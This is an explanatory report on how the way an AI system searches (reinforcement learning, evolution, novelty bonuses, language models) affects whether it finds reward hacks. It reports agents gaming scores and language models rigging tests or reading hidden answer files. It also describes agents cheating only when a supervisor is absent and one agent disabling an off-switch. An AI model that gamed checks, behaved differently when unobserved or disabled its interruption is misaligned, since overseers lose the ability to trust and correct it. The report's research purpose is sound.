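# How the Way an AI System Searches Affects Whether It Finds Unintended Solutions

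## What an unintended solution is, and what a search does

Designers of AI systems usually specify a score, such as points in a game or the number of tests a program passes, rather than the behaviour they want. An automatic search, such as training, then tries different behaviours and keeps the ones that score well. Sometimes the search finds behaviour that scores well without doing the intended task, which researchers call reward hacking or specification gaming.

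The standard example of an unintended solution comes from *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an OpenAI post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei about an agent the company trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. In this field, an agent is a program that observes a situation and picks actions. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, in which the agent acts and receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. The agent's policy is the rule that determines its next action from what it observes. In current systems, a neural network usually computes the policy.

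OpenAI used the game's own score as the reward. CoastRunners gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, and OpenAI assumed that a boat that scored well would also race well. Instead, the trained agent drove in a wide circle in an isolated lagoon, repeatedly knocking over the same three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored about 20 percent more than human players did on average, and more than any boat can earn by finishing the course normally.

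### Observed and intended scores

The *specification* of a task is the reward, set of tests or scoring rule that a search uses to evaluate solutions. In CoastRunners it was the game score. A solution's *observed score* is the score it gets under the specification, and its *intended score* is the score the designers would give it if they could measure what they want. Circling the lagoon has a high observed score and an intended score of roughly zero, so it is an *exploit*, a solution that scores well on the specification without doing what the designers intended.

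*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) formalizes the split between the two scores. It presents a set of test worlds on a grid, each with a reward function R that the agent receives and a performance function R* that it never sees. One is a simplified version of CoastRunners. The agent gets 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction, while R* measures its clockwise motion around the track minus any motion the other way. An agent that steps back and forth over a single arrow tile can collect as much reward as one that drives laps, but its R* stays near zero. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026), GPT-5-mini settled into the same two-tile loop in a text version of the grid.

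Leike and colleagues could write down R* because they had built the environment themselves. They point out that outside such toy environments, R* exists only implicitly, in the behaviour the designer wants, and neither the agent nor the designer can look it up. So nobody can detect an exploit from a rising score alone, and someone has to watch what the agent does.

What counts as part of the specification is partly a choice. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, count the training environment as well as the reward. They therefore include a simulated robot that was meant to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Its designers had rewarded roughly the right behavior but got the physics wrong. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of such cases, separate flawed rewards from flawed environments but concede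 that the boundary is fuzzy. This report includes simulator bugs because the score depends on the simulator's output. Terminology also varies. Dharna and colleagues use "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" interchangeably, whereas *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "reward hacking" for training and "specification gaming" for models already in use.

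### Surprises, failures and wrong goals

An exploit usually surprises the people who find it, but many surprising solutions are welcome. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Go against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. Move 37 of the second game, which AlphaGo won, was a shoulder hit on the fifth line of the board. Players learn from childhood to make that move only on the third or fourth line. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* gives the move a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that professional commentators first took it for a mistake, but about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo. AlphaGo's specification was to win under the rules of Go, which was also what DeepMind wanted, so the two scores agreed even though the move defied the spectators' expectations.

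Ordinary failure is easier to distinguish from an unintended solution, because it gets a low score on both the observed and the intended measure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that could find its way around a three-dimensional course and visit coloured spheres in the right order. When its view was flipped upside down, its ability broke down, and it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent.

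An agent can also keep its abilities but pursue the wrong goal, even when the reward was right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game whose only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. In every training level, the coin was at the far right. When the researchers moved it to random spots, the agents dodged obstacles as skilfully as before but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They had learned to go right, which had always led to the coin during training.

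An agent that runs past the coin can look a lot like the boat that circles the lagoon, but their scores differ. The boat earns points for as long as it circles. The agent earns nothing for running past the coin, so its behaviour is bad according to the specification, but training never tested that case. The remedies therefore differ too. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the coin problem by placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels, without changing the reward, whereas the boat can keep earning points in the lagoon until someone changes the scoring or the course. This distinction depends on a fairly narrow reading of "specification". On the broader reading that Krakovna and colleagues prefer, a coin that never moves would also count as a flaw in the specification. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that one system can have both problems,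 if the reward is wrong and the agent then learns something different from that reward.

### Who decides what counts

Calling a solution an exploit is a judgement about what the designers wanted, and that judgement can differ for very similar behaviour. In 1994 Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could walk, and scored them by their average ground speed during ten simulated seconds. He got tall, rigid bodies that fell over, some of them adding a somersault to carry the speed further. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) classify this as the result of a badly chosen score. They also describe a six-legged robot whose designers asked for the fastest gait at every possible level of foot contact, down to zero, which they thought impossible. The search produced a robot that lay on its back and walked on its elbows. Lehman and colleagues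 list this gait among legitimate solutions that exceeded expectations. Eight years later, a paper by Dharna, Lehman, Clune and others called the same gait an exploit.

Both papers have their facts right. The elbow-walker is useful to someone mapping every way a damaged robot might still move, but not to someone who needs the robot to carry a camera on its back. Krakovna and colleagues describe a spectrum with move 37 at one end. At the other end is a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one but was rewarded for the height of the red block's underside, so it turned the block over. They say there is no objective way to draw a line between the two ends. They also point out that for a researcher who only wants to know how good a learning algorithm is at getting reward, finding a loophole is a good sign. CoastRunners was part of an internal OpenAI benchmark for learning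 algorithms, and the boat did very well on that narrow test.

An agent can't tell from its reward alone whether a solution is unintended. Another of the grids that Leike and colleagues built rewards an agent for the number of tomato plants that look watered, and contains a bucket that makes every plant look watered when the agent wears it over its head. Leike and colleagues ask how the agent should know that using the bucket is a cheat, when turning on a sprinkler would be an ingenious solution.

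### The loop

Every search considered here repeats the same cycle. It proposes a candidate, which might be a single move, a stretch of play or a whole computer program, and scores it using the specification. Selection then keeps, copies or reinforces candidates according to their observed scores, and the next proposals build on the results. *AgentDiscover* (2026), which presents a system for automated scientific discovery, describes the usual arrangement in similar terms, with a "proposer" that writes candidates, an "evaluator" that scores them and a search algorithm that picks which past candidates to build on. In the CoastRunners case, the candidates were stretches of play, and selection meant adjusting the policy after each batch of reward.

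Nothing in this cycle uses the intended score, so if a lap and a two-tile shuffle earn the same reward, selection doesn't favor the lap. Searches can differ in which of the two they propose as a candidate, and how early. A flawed specification rewards an exploit, but the search still has to propose it. The scoring flaw in CoastRunners was there for human players too, yet people mostly race to the finish, and OpenAI remarks that a program that learned by imitating them would have done the same.

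Searches differ most in how they produce the next candidate, and the simplest way is at random. An untrained agent acts more or less at random, and training makes it favour the actions that happened to earn reward. Many methods deliberately keep some randomness. Rainbow, one of the two learning algorithms that Leike and colleagues tested, began in most of the grids by choosing every action at random, and after 900,000 of its million training steps it still chose one action in a hundred that way.

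Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates, copies those that score best, and makes small random changes (mutations) to the copies. The specification is called a fitness function; for a legged robot, it might be the distance covered before a fall. Because each mutation alters a candidate that has already scored well, small gains can accumulate over generations.

A planner looks ahead by trying out candidate moves in a model before making one. A model is anything that predicts what would follow from an action. For Go, the model can simply be the rules, which specify exactly how each move changes the board. For a robot or a video game, it may be a neural network that learned its predictions from experience, and those predictions can be wrong.

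The newest source of candidates is the language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text and code, most of it written by people, to continue a given passage. When given a programming task, it writes the kind of program that people tend to write. Unlike random guesses, its first attempts therefore lean towards familiar solutions and familiar shortcuts.

Real systems often combine these methods. AlphaGo learned plausible moves from human games, improved them by reinforcement learning against itself, and looked ahead along the most promising lines during play, so move 37 is hard to attribute to any one of these. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and started from completely random play. According to Hassabis, a later DeepMind system, AlphaProof, combines language models with AlphaGo-style search to prove theorems. In AlphaEvolve, which *Mathematical exploration and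 discovery at scale* (2025) applies to open problems in mathematics, the outer loop is evolutionary. It maintains a population of programs, scores them numerically, and keeps some of the better ones. The mutations come from a language model that reads the surviving programs and writes new ones based on them. AgentDiscover also lets the model choose which past candidates to build on, which a fixed algorithm did previously. "Evolutionary" or "planning" therefore often describes only one part of a system, and when such a system finds an exploit, identifying which part was responsible takes some care.

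Krakovna and colleagues suggest why the source of candidates should matter for safety. If a specification is slightly wrong, they argue, a very good algorithm might find an intricate solution far from the intended one, while a poorer algorithm would miss it and end up closer to what the designers wanted. The opposite is equally plausible, since a weak search may find a simple exploit and stop there, while a stronger one continues and finds that the intended task scores higher. In the grid where GPT-5-mini settled on an unintended solution, another language model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, drove proper laps and also averaged a higher *observed* score, 24.1 against 9.4.

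The question here is how the way of searching affects exploits when the specification, flaws included, stays the same. This covers how often exploits turn up, by what route, and whether better search, meaning a higher observed score from the same number of trials, makes them more or less likely. Running more trials is a different change and may affect exploits differently.

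## What decides whether a search finds an exploit

Whether a search finds and keeps an exploit depends partly on how many candidates it tries and how probable the exploit is under its *proposal distribution*, the probabilities with which it generates each new candidate. It also depends on whether a series of small, rewarded steps leads to the exploit, and on how the exploit's observed score compares with the intended solution's.

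### Found first or ever found

The simplest case is a search that draws every candidate independently from one fixed proposal distribution, like someone rolling dice. If each try has probability p of being an exploit, all n tries miss with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one exploit is

1 − (1 − p)^n

This probability rises towards 1 as n grows, however small p is. An exploit that comes up once in 100,000 tries has about a 1 percent chance of appearing in 1,000 tries, and a 50 percent chance of appearing in about 69,000.

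Many searches stop at the first candidate that passes, so it also matters whether an exploit or an intended solution comes up first. Call their probabilities p_e and p_i. A try that produces neither just leads to another draw. The exploit ends the search on try k + 1 with probability (1 − p_e − p_i)^k × p_e, and summing this over every k from zero upwards gives the chance that the exploit comes first:

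p_e / (p_e + p_i)

On a programming task with weak tests, a weak search might write an intended solution once in 1,000 tries and an exploit once in 100,000. The exploit would then come first about 1 percent of the time. If a middling search writes an intended solution once in 10 tries and an exploit once in 50, the exploit comes first 17 percent of the time. If a strong search writes an intended solution once in 2 tries and an exploit once in 100, that falls to 2 percent. But if the strong search runs for 1,000 tries instead of stopping at the first solution that passes the tests, it will almost surely produce an exploit.

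| Search | p_i | p_e | Exploit comes first | At least one exploit in 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1/1,000 | 1/100,000 | 1% | 1% |
| Middling | 1/10 | 1/50 | 17% | over 99.99% |
| Strong | 1/2 | 1/100 | 2% | over 99.99% |
| Strong, with rarer exploits | 1/2 | 1/1,000 | 0.2% | 63% |

The two measures can move in opposite directions. From the top row to the bottom row, the chance that the exploit is found first falls from 1 percent to 0.2 percent, while the chance that it is ever found rises from 1 percent to 63 percent. This happens because p_e grows a hundredfold and p_i grows five hundredfold. The chance of being found first depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, while the chance of ever being found depends only on p_e and the number of tries.

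Which measure matters depends on what happens after the first success. The ratio matters to an engineer who installs the first program that passes the tests. If the search continues in the hope of a higher score, or someone trains a model on every passing program, even one exploit among 1,000 candidates may cause trouble. The weak search also looks safe partly because it would find neither kind of solution in 36 percent of runs of 1,000 tries.

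### More search and better search

More search means drawing more candidates from the same proposal distribution. This makes the search more likely to find an exploit, but it doesn't change the odds of finding one before an intended solution.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied this with language models that write programs repeatedly until one passes a set of tests. They accepted programs that passed the limited tests in the HumanEval coding benchmark, then ran them against a much larger set of hidden tests. A program that passes the limited tests but fails the larger set counts as an exploit here, even if it only has an ordinary bug that the limited tests missed. Drawing more samples can't lower the share of such programs among those that pass the limited tests. This share was higher for weaker models, and many of them could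 not have matched the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model, even with unlimited attempts. When Stroebl and colleagues added a penalty for returning a wrong program, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even with no penalty for computation. If the penalty for a wrong program is larger than the benefit of a correct one, it can be best not to use a weak model at all.

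More search also matters during training. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained small language models in 325 reinforcement learning runs on programming problems whose tests had loopholes. The models made 16 to 64 attempts at each problem per training step. With more attempts per problem, hacks could make up at least half of all attempts earlier in training. Deng and colleagues suggest that extra attempts make a rare hack more likely to appear, after which training can reinforce it. By the formula, if an exploit has a probability of 1 in 100 on each attempt, going from 16 attempts to 64 raises the chance of seeing it at least once from 15 percent to 47 percent.

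Better search, by contrast, achieves a higher observed score with the same number of tries. This requires a different proposal distribution or a better way of building on past results, and it can change p_i, p_e or both. Because the observed score counts exploits as successes, a search can count as better just because it finds exploits more often. In the worked example, the step from weak to middling search makes an exploit much more likely to come first, and the step from middling to strong reverses most of that increase. The move to stronger models in the tests by Stroebl and colleagues resembles the second step. The formula does not imply that other tasks must follow the same pattern.

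### Reachability

So far, every candidate has been drawn independently, but most searches build on what they have already found. A solution is *reachable* if a search can get to it from the current candidate through a chain of small changes, each of which earns some reward.

Whether a search can reach an exploit step by step can matter more than any realistic increase in the number of tries. Suppose an exploit needs five particular changes, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of appearing in a given try. A search that has to get all five right at once succeeds, on average, once in 10 billion tries. If each change raises the observed score and the search keeps it, each takes 100 tries on average, and the whole exploit takes about 500. If one of the intermediate changes doesn't raise the score, a search that only keeps improvements may stall there.

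The same is true of the intended solution, so designers often add rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping. But shaping can also create a path to an exploit. Krakovna and colleagues describe the points for hitting targets in CoastRunners as a shaping reward. The boat earned points for each target, so a policy that hit a few more targets than before always scored higher, whether or not it got closer to the finish.

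A simpler case comes from *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of the public list of exploits that Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind began in 2018. In 1998, Randlov and Alstrom rewarded a bicycle-riding agent for staying upright and for making progress towards a goal, but did not penalise it for moving away. It learned to ride in circles around the goal. Krakovna and colleagues note that a shaping reward, such as the one for progress, can change which policy is best unless it is "potential-based". Roughly, this means each step earns the change in some fixed measure of progress, so moving away loses as much reward as moving closer gained, and a full circle earns nothing overall.

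Rewarded steps may not lead to the intended solution. Dharna and colleagues cite Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman's argument that, for hard enough problems, the stepping stones to a solution rarely look like progress by the measure the designers chose. If so, a search that follows its score closely can easily reach a crude exploit but have no path to the intended solution. An intricate exploit can be just as hard to reach, though, so the argument doesn't imply that exploits are easier to find in general. What a search can reach also depends on the size of its steps. A language model can rewrite a whole function in one try, so it can sometimes reach an exploit or intended solution that a search changing one line at a time would not.

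### Which solution scores higher

Once a search has found both an exploit and an intended solution, selection depends on their observed scores. The exploit scored higher in CoastRunners but lower when language models played the grid version of the game.

This ordering decides whether more search helps or hurts. For example, the middling search from the table might run for a fixed number of tries and keep the candidate with the highest observed score. If the exploit scores higher, the search ends with an exploit 18 percent of the time after 10 tries and 87 percent of the time after 100, since one exploit is enough to beat every intended solution. If the exploit scores lower and the probabilities stay the same, the search ends with an exploit 7 percent of the time after 10 tries and about once in 42,000 runs after 100, because the exploit is kept only when no intended solution has been found.

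Ties are also common, because many specifications score a program only on whether it passes. In the experiments by Deng and colleagues, a program earned 0.5 points for compiling and 3 more for passing either the real tests or the weaker check that the loophole exposed. An exploit and a correct solution therefore earned the same score, so the outcome depended on how often each appeared and how training used it afterwards.

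### Where independence fails

Both formulas assume that attempts are independent. This is reasonable for repeated samples from a fixed language model on a single problem, and for a batch of attempts between two training updates. It is false over a whole training run, because selection changes the distribution that later attempts are drawn from.

The runs by Deng and colleagues show how large this effect can be. They used a simulator of the training process to choose four promising orders for the same set of problems, and exploits became dominant 96.6 percent later on average than with four more ordinary orders. If tries were independent, the order of the problems would not change how many exploits turned up over a run. They could not predict the timing from how often the model hacked before training, since some models with higher initial rates took longer to reach the point where hacks dominated.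 In one setting, the rarer type of hack, writing the expected answers directly into the program, eventually overtook a more common type. Reinforcing a hack on one problem can also make hacks more likely on others, and an early success can crowd out alternatives altogether, which is known as lock-in.

Memory lets one try affect the next even when nobody updates the model. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had three language models play the word-guessing game Wordle ten times in a row while remembering earlier games. The answer was in a hidden file that the models could find and open. They often played several games before first opening it, but after opening it once, a model almost always opened it again. For such a model, the ten games are closer to one long try than to ten independent ones.

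An average probability can also mislead, because tasks differ. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reported that the share of correct answers among 10,000 samples varied enormously between mathematics problems. Exploits may be just as unevenly spread. If every task has a 1 in 100 chance of an exploit per try, 100 tries will find one in about 63 percent of tasks. If instead one task in ten has a 1 in 10 chance and the rest have none, the average is still 1 in 100, but no number of tries will find exploits in more than 10 percent of tasks.

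Difficulty also affects which kind of solution a search finds first. Stroebl and colleagues observe that problems needing more attempts tend to be harder and to yield more false positives, so a late first success is more suspect than an early one. Roth and colleagues made three puzzles progressively harder, for instance by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle, while leaving the same kinds of shortcut available. Hacking became more common for most of the models and puzzles. The formula predicts this if p_i falls while p_e stays the same. But language models read the task before they act, so a hard puzzle may also prompt them to look for a shortcut, which would raise p_e.

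### Why collections of cases give no rates

The exploits that researchers have already recorded would be a convenient basis for estimating these probabilities. Krakovna's list is the obvious place to start, and a later copy of it, titled *Goal Misgeneralisation*, labels each case by the type of system involved. Its 69 entries break down as follows:

| Type of system | Entries |
|---|---|
| Evolutionary search (all labels) | 26 |
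| Reinforcement learning | 24 |
| Language model | 7 |
| Reward modelling (the reward comes from a model of human judgements) | 5 |
| PlayFun, a program that plays Nintendo games | 3 |
| Other or unknown | 4 |

We can't tell from this list whether evolution and reinforcement learning are about equally prone to exploits, or whether language models are much less so, because nobody recorded how many searches of each type ran without finding one. Twenty-six exploits would be alarming in a hundred runs but not in a million, so comparing rates requires the total number of runs for each type.

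The way cases get onto the list distorts the count further. Going by the credits in *Specification Gaming Examples*, 13 of the 26 evolutionary cases came from the collection by Lehman and colleagues. They had sent a call for anecdotes to digital evolution mailing lists, received 90 submissions, and published 32 as a "greatest hits" selection. Half of the evolutionary total therefore comes from one group asking one research community for its best stories. Lehman and colleagues also say that most such results are never published, because researchers treat them as bugs to fix rather than as findings. Publicity also brings in submissions. A comment under *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a post about the list, attributes a number of new ones to "the recent attention".

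Some work is counted more than once. Three of the evolutionary entries come from work Karl Sims published in 1994, and all five reward-modelling entries come from two papers. The evolutionary cases run from the 1980s to 2019 and mostly involve simulated bodies, circuits and games, whereas the language-model cases date from 2017 to 2023 and involve text. Any difference between the two groups could come from the tasks, the computers of the time or the care that went into the scoring.

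The labels also don't reliably show how a system searched. At least three of the reinforcement learning entries involve a learned model of the world, so they are evidence about planning as much as about trial and error. No entry is labeled "random search", which may mean only that people rarely use it on its own or rarely write about it when they do. Two of the seven language-model entries describe Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatening one user and arguing with another about the date, and it's debatable whether those are exploits.

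Collections of examples can still show that a behavior occurs. Dharna and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning later produced exploits much like those that evolutionary algorithms had found, including a simulated body that fell forward to cover ground and a humanoid robot that moved along on its hips. They conclude that reward hacking isn't specific to one kind of algorithm, and a handful of well-documented cases is enough to support that conclusion. Measuring how often each algorithm does it takes experiments.

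### What a fair comparison needs

To compare kinds of search, researchers have to give each one the same task, the same specification, flaws included, and the same range of possible solutions. Dharna and colleagues note that programs offer more ways to cheat than constrained behaviours do, because a program can interfere with the computer that evaluates it. If one search writes programs and another adjusts the joints of a simulated leg, the first may find more exploits only because more are available to it.

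The searches being compared must also have the same budget, which can be measured in more than one way. Allowing each search the same number of scored candidates is the natural choice for testing whether one method searches better or only searches more. But a random mutation takes very little computation to produce, while a large language model needs a lot to write a program, so allowing equal computing time could give a different result. The stopping rule must match as well, since a search that stops at its first success has less chance of finding an exploit than one that uses its whole budget.

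The experimenter then has to detect exploits in the same way for every search, preferably by checking all candidates and not just the winners. Studies define exploits differently. Deng and colleagues count an attempt as a hack if it contains a rigged test function, even when the program is correct. Roth and colleagues count any reading of a hidden answer file, whether or not the model wins. Both definitions are sensible for their purposes, but the rates from the two studies can't be compared.

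The results should also give the *discovery rate* and say whether it is the share of runs or the share of candidates in which an exploit appears. For the strong search in the worked example, the rate is 1 percent of candidates but nearly 100 percent of runs of 1,000 tries. A single run isn't enough, because chance plays a large part. Deng and colleagues repeated the same training setup with different random seeds and saw exploits take over at different times. Measuring the rate of intended solutions also helps, because a search that finds no solutions of any kind could otherwise look safe. In automated program repair, researchers have measured the density of wrong patches that pass the tests, which is close to measuring p_e directly.

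Roth and colleagues meet many of these conditions. They planted known shortcuts in 21 text games, logged every use of them automatically, and reported how often models won without cheating. Their results also show that relying on a single exploit can mislead. Grok-4.1-fast opened hidden answer files in 56 percent of its runs, against 12 percent for qwen3.6-plus. In games with a planted bug, the order reversed, with 32 percent for grok-4.1-fast and 50 percent for qwen3.6-plus. However, the study does not compare language models with other kinds of search, and its detector can catch only the shortcuts that the designers planted.

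## Random exploration and bonuses for novelty

The simplest searches try actions at random, so their chance of finding an exploit is easy to calculate. Researchers call this undirected exploration, because nothing steers the agent towards places it hasn't been. Directed exploration steers the agent, often with a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations.

### Acting at random

A common undirected method is epsilon-greedy. The agent estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring. At every step it picks an action uniformly at random with probability ε (epsilon), and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate. Designers usually start with a high ε and lower it during training, as in the Rainbow schedule described earlier.

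Other algorithms have no separate random mode. Their policy gives each action a probability, and the agent draws its next action accordingly. To delay lock-in, designers add an entropy bonus to the quantity that training maximizes. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probabilities p(a) over the actions:

H = −Σ p(a) log p(a)

With four actions, the entropy H is about 1.39 if the agent is equally likely to pick each one and zero if it always picks the same one. A small weight sets how much H counts relative to reward.

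Suppose an exploit needs k particular actions in a row, and the agent has m actions to choose from at each step. An agent that acts uniformly at random gets the whole sequence right with probability m^−k. With four actions, the odds are:

| Exact moves needed | Chance per attempt | Expected successes in a million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 16 | 62,500 |
| 5 | 1 in 1,024 | 977 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,048,576 | about 1 |
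| 20 | 1 in 1.1 trillion | about 0.000001 |

Random exploration very often finds an exploit that is two moves away, but almost never finds one that needs twenty exact moves. The same is true of random search over program patches, where the number of edits matters instead of the number of moves.

The odds get worse as ε falls. With ε at 0.01 and four actions, the agent makes any particular random move once in 400 steps, so it makes three specific departures from its usual actions in a row about once in 64 million attempts. The agent can still reach a long sequence if it learns most of it from rewards along the way.

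The formula also assumes that only one sequence of actions works, when often many reach the same state. Even so, undirected exploration can fail completely. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game, the player earns no points until picking up a key, which requires climbing down a ladder, jumping onto a pole and then a platform, climbing down again, avoiding an enemy and climbing another ladder. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that DQN, the algorithm Rainbow extends, scored 0 after 200 million frames with epsilon-greedy exploration. Such an agent won't find any exploit that requires the key, but only because it can't play the game well enough to reach it.

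### The 2017 gridworlds

Leike and colleagues tested two algorithms in their grids. Rainbow explored with epsilon-greedy, while A2C sampled from its policy and had an entropy bonus with a starting weight between 0.01 and 0.1. Each algorithm trained for a million steps per grid with 20 random seeds, and Leike and colleagues discarded the worst quarter of the runs. At each step, the agents chose one of four moves and lost one point.

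In Boat Race, the grid version of CoastRunners, both algorithms learned to step back and forth instead of completing laps. The track is a ring of eight tiles, four of them with arrows. From an arrow tile, one pair of moves takes the agent to the next arrow, and another takes it off the tile and back on. Both pairs earn the same reward, and a random agent has a 1 in 16 chance of making each. Training may have settled on stepping back and forth because it requires the agent to learn the right move on only two tiles, while a lap requires it on all eight.

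The Absent Supervisor grid has a long and a short path to a goal worth 50 points. The short path crosses a yellow tile. A supervisor is present in half the episodes, chosen at random, and the agent can see whether the supervisor is there. The agent loses 30 points for crossing the tile only when the supervisor is present. The designers wanted the agent to take the long path every time, so the hidden performance function deducts 30 points for every crossing. Both algorithms learned to take the short path whenever the supervisor was absent. Finding this exploit took no unusual exploration, since the agent only had to try both paths under both conditions.

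A2C and Rainbow also behaved alike in the tomato grid, where both used the bucket. They differed in a grid with an off-switch, where A2C learned to press a button that disabled the interruption mechanism and Rainbow was indifferent to interruptions. Leike and colleagues attribute this difference to how the two algorithms learn from an interrupted action, not to how they explore.

How A2C and Rainbow explored did matter in two grids where the reward matched what the designers wanted. In one, an adversary guesses which of two boxes the agent will open and puts the reward in the other, so the best strategy is to choose unpredictably. A2C could learn to do this directly, because its policy is a set of probabilities. Rainbow learned to walk into a wall until one of its random moves sent it left or right. This worked reasonably well until ε fell so low that random moves became rare.

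In the other grid, the agent could drink whisky for 5 points on its way to gold worth 50, but the whisky made 90 percent of its later moves random. Rainbow drank it because its learning rule values each action as if the agent could always follow up with the best moves. When Rainbow used the Sarsa rule instead, which accounts for the random moves, it learned to avoid the whisky. Leike and colleagues did not run A2C in this grid because A2C has no ε, the random-move rate that the whisky raises.

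These results don't show how the two methods compare on distant exploits, because every exploit in the grids was close by. More undirected exploration doesn't necessarily solve the problem of nearby exploits. When Çağatan and Zhao trained language models on text versions of the grids, neither prompts to explore nor entropy bonuses removed it.

### Rewarding the unfamiliar

Researchers often add a novelty bonus to the task's own reward to get agents further than random moves can take them. In the simplest version, the agent receives a bonus for every situation it reaches, and the bonus shrinks with each repeat visit. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli et al., 2020) describes such bonuses as "reward bridges" between states where the task itself gives a reward. A bonus can make a distant solution reachable by rewarding steps that would otherwise earn nothing.

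Counting visits works poorly when observations are images, because two screens are rarely identical. A curiosity bonus avoids this problem by using a network that learns to predict what the agent will observe next. The bonus grows with the prediction error, which should be high in places the agent hardly knows and fall as they become familiar.

But some things never become predictable. Pathak and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, give the example of leaves moving in the wind, which would hold an agent's attention forever if its bonus depended on its errors in predicting every pixel. This is usually called the noisy-TV problem, after a thought experiment in which a curious agent gets stuck watching a television that shows random images.

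*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) builds a test world in which the unavoidable prediction error is known exactly. In half of its 30-by-30 grid, each visit to a cell produces a new random pattern of 200 black or white pixels. The best possible prediction is 0.5 for every pixel, which leaves an error of √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07, however long the network trains. An agent given a bonus equal to this error would therefore keep earning it for as long as it stayed in that half.

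Pathak and colleagues tried to avoid the trap by predicting only the features of a scene that the agent can affect. They trained a network to infer the agent's action from the observations before and after it, and used the features that this network relied on. Leaves don't help with that task, so training doesn't encourage the network to represent them.

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) demonstrated a gap in this fix. They put a TV in a maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel, so the picture depended on what the agent did. The TV drastically slowed learning, both with the features Pathak and colleagues had proposed and with random ones, although some agents eventually learned to reach the goal consistently. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) points out more generally that agents can get stuck on any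 randomness they cause themselves.

Another approach, random network distillation (RND), starts with a network that has random weights and never changes, as *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) explains. A second network learns to reproduce the first one's output for each state the agent visits, and its error is the bonus. The second network doesn't have to predict what happens next, and the correct output for a given state is always the same, so its error can fall with training even if the next state is random. For example, the bonus for watching a TV that flips between ten pictures would soon shrink.

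A TV whose images never repeat could still attract an RND agent, depending on what the networks receive as input. *Curiosity-Critic* therefore tests one version of RND that receives the agent's row and column, which become familiar, and another that receives the pixels, which practically never repeat.

Watching the TV fits the definition of an exploit, since novelty isn't a goal of the task. Designers add the novelty bonus to help the agent find the task's reward, but training reinforces whatever raises the total of the two. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) calls TV-watching a reward-hacking policy. A novelty bonus therefore gives the agent a second score to game, even if the original reward has no flaws.

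This has happened outside test worlds. Dharna and colleagues report that Peter Whidden trained an agent to play the video game Pokémon Red with a bonus for any screen that differed enough from all those it had stored. The bonus quickly got the agent out of the starting room. The agent then stayed in a part of the first town with animated water, flowers and people walking about, because their changing combinations kept producing "new" screens. Whidden fixed this by requiring a larger difference before a screen counted as new. An agent stuck like this is also unlikely to find exploits in the game's main reward, because it has stopped exploring the rest of the game.

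### Going back before exploring

An algorithm can also direct a search without rewarding the agent for novelty. Adrien Ecoffet, Joost Huizinga and colleagues introduced an algorithm that does this in *Go-Explore* (2019) and developed it further in *First return, then explore* (2020). Go-Explore keeps an archive of situations it has reached, returns to a promising one, and explores from there.

The archive can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed to find a long sequence of moves. Suppose the sequence has twenty moves, with four possible actions at each, and the search saves its position after every five correct moves. Each stretch of five takes about 1,024 attempts, so the whole sequence takes about 4,100 instead of 1.1 trillion. This is an idealized case, since the archive has to keep the right positions and the search has to choose them. But the intermediate positions don't need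 to earn any reward, so both exploits and intended solutions that are many moves away become easier to reach.

In Montezuma's Revenge, Go-Explore got far enough to run into two bugs. In one, the counter rolled over when the score passed 1 million, and the Atari software reported this to the agent as a reward of minus 1 million. No earlier algorithm had come close to that score. After Ecoffet and colleagues patched the bug, Go-Explore substantially beat the human record of 1.2 million. Only a strong search could reach this flaw in the specification, but it wasn't an exploit, because it penalized good play.

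The other bug stopped a player on its last life from advancing to the next level. This affected one version of Go-Explore, which trains a policy to return to archived situations, because the agent had learned to sacrifice lives. The game did not penalize deaths, and dying could get the agent past a hazard or back to a room's entrance faster. The agent therefore often reached the treasure room at the end of a level on its last life and got stuck. Ecoffet and colleagues responded by ending the episode at the first death for this version. The 2019 paper had said that dying gives the player new options in another game, Pitfall, but not in Montezuma's Revenge, so the later agent was using death in a way its designers had apparently overlooked.

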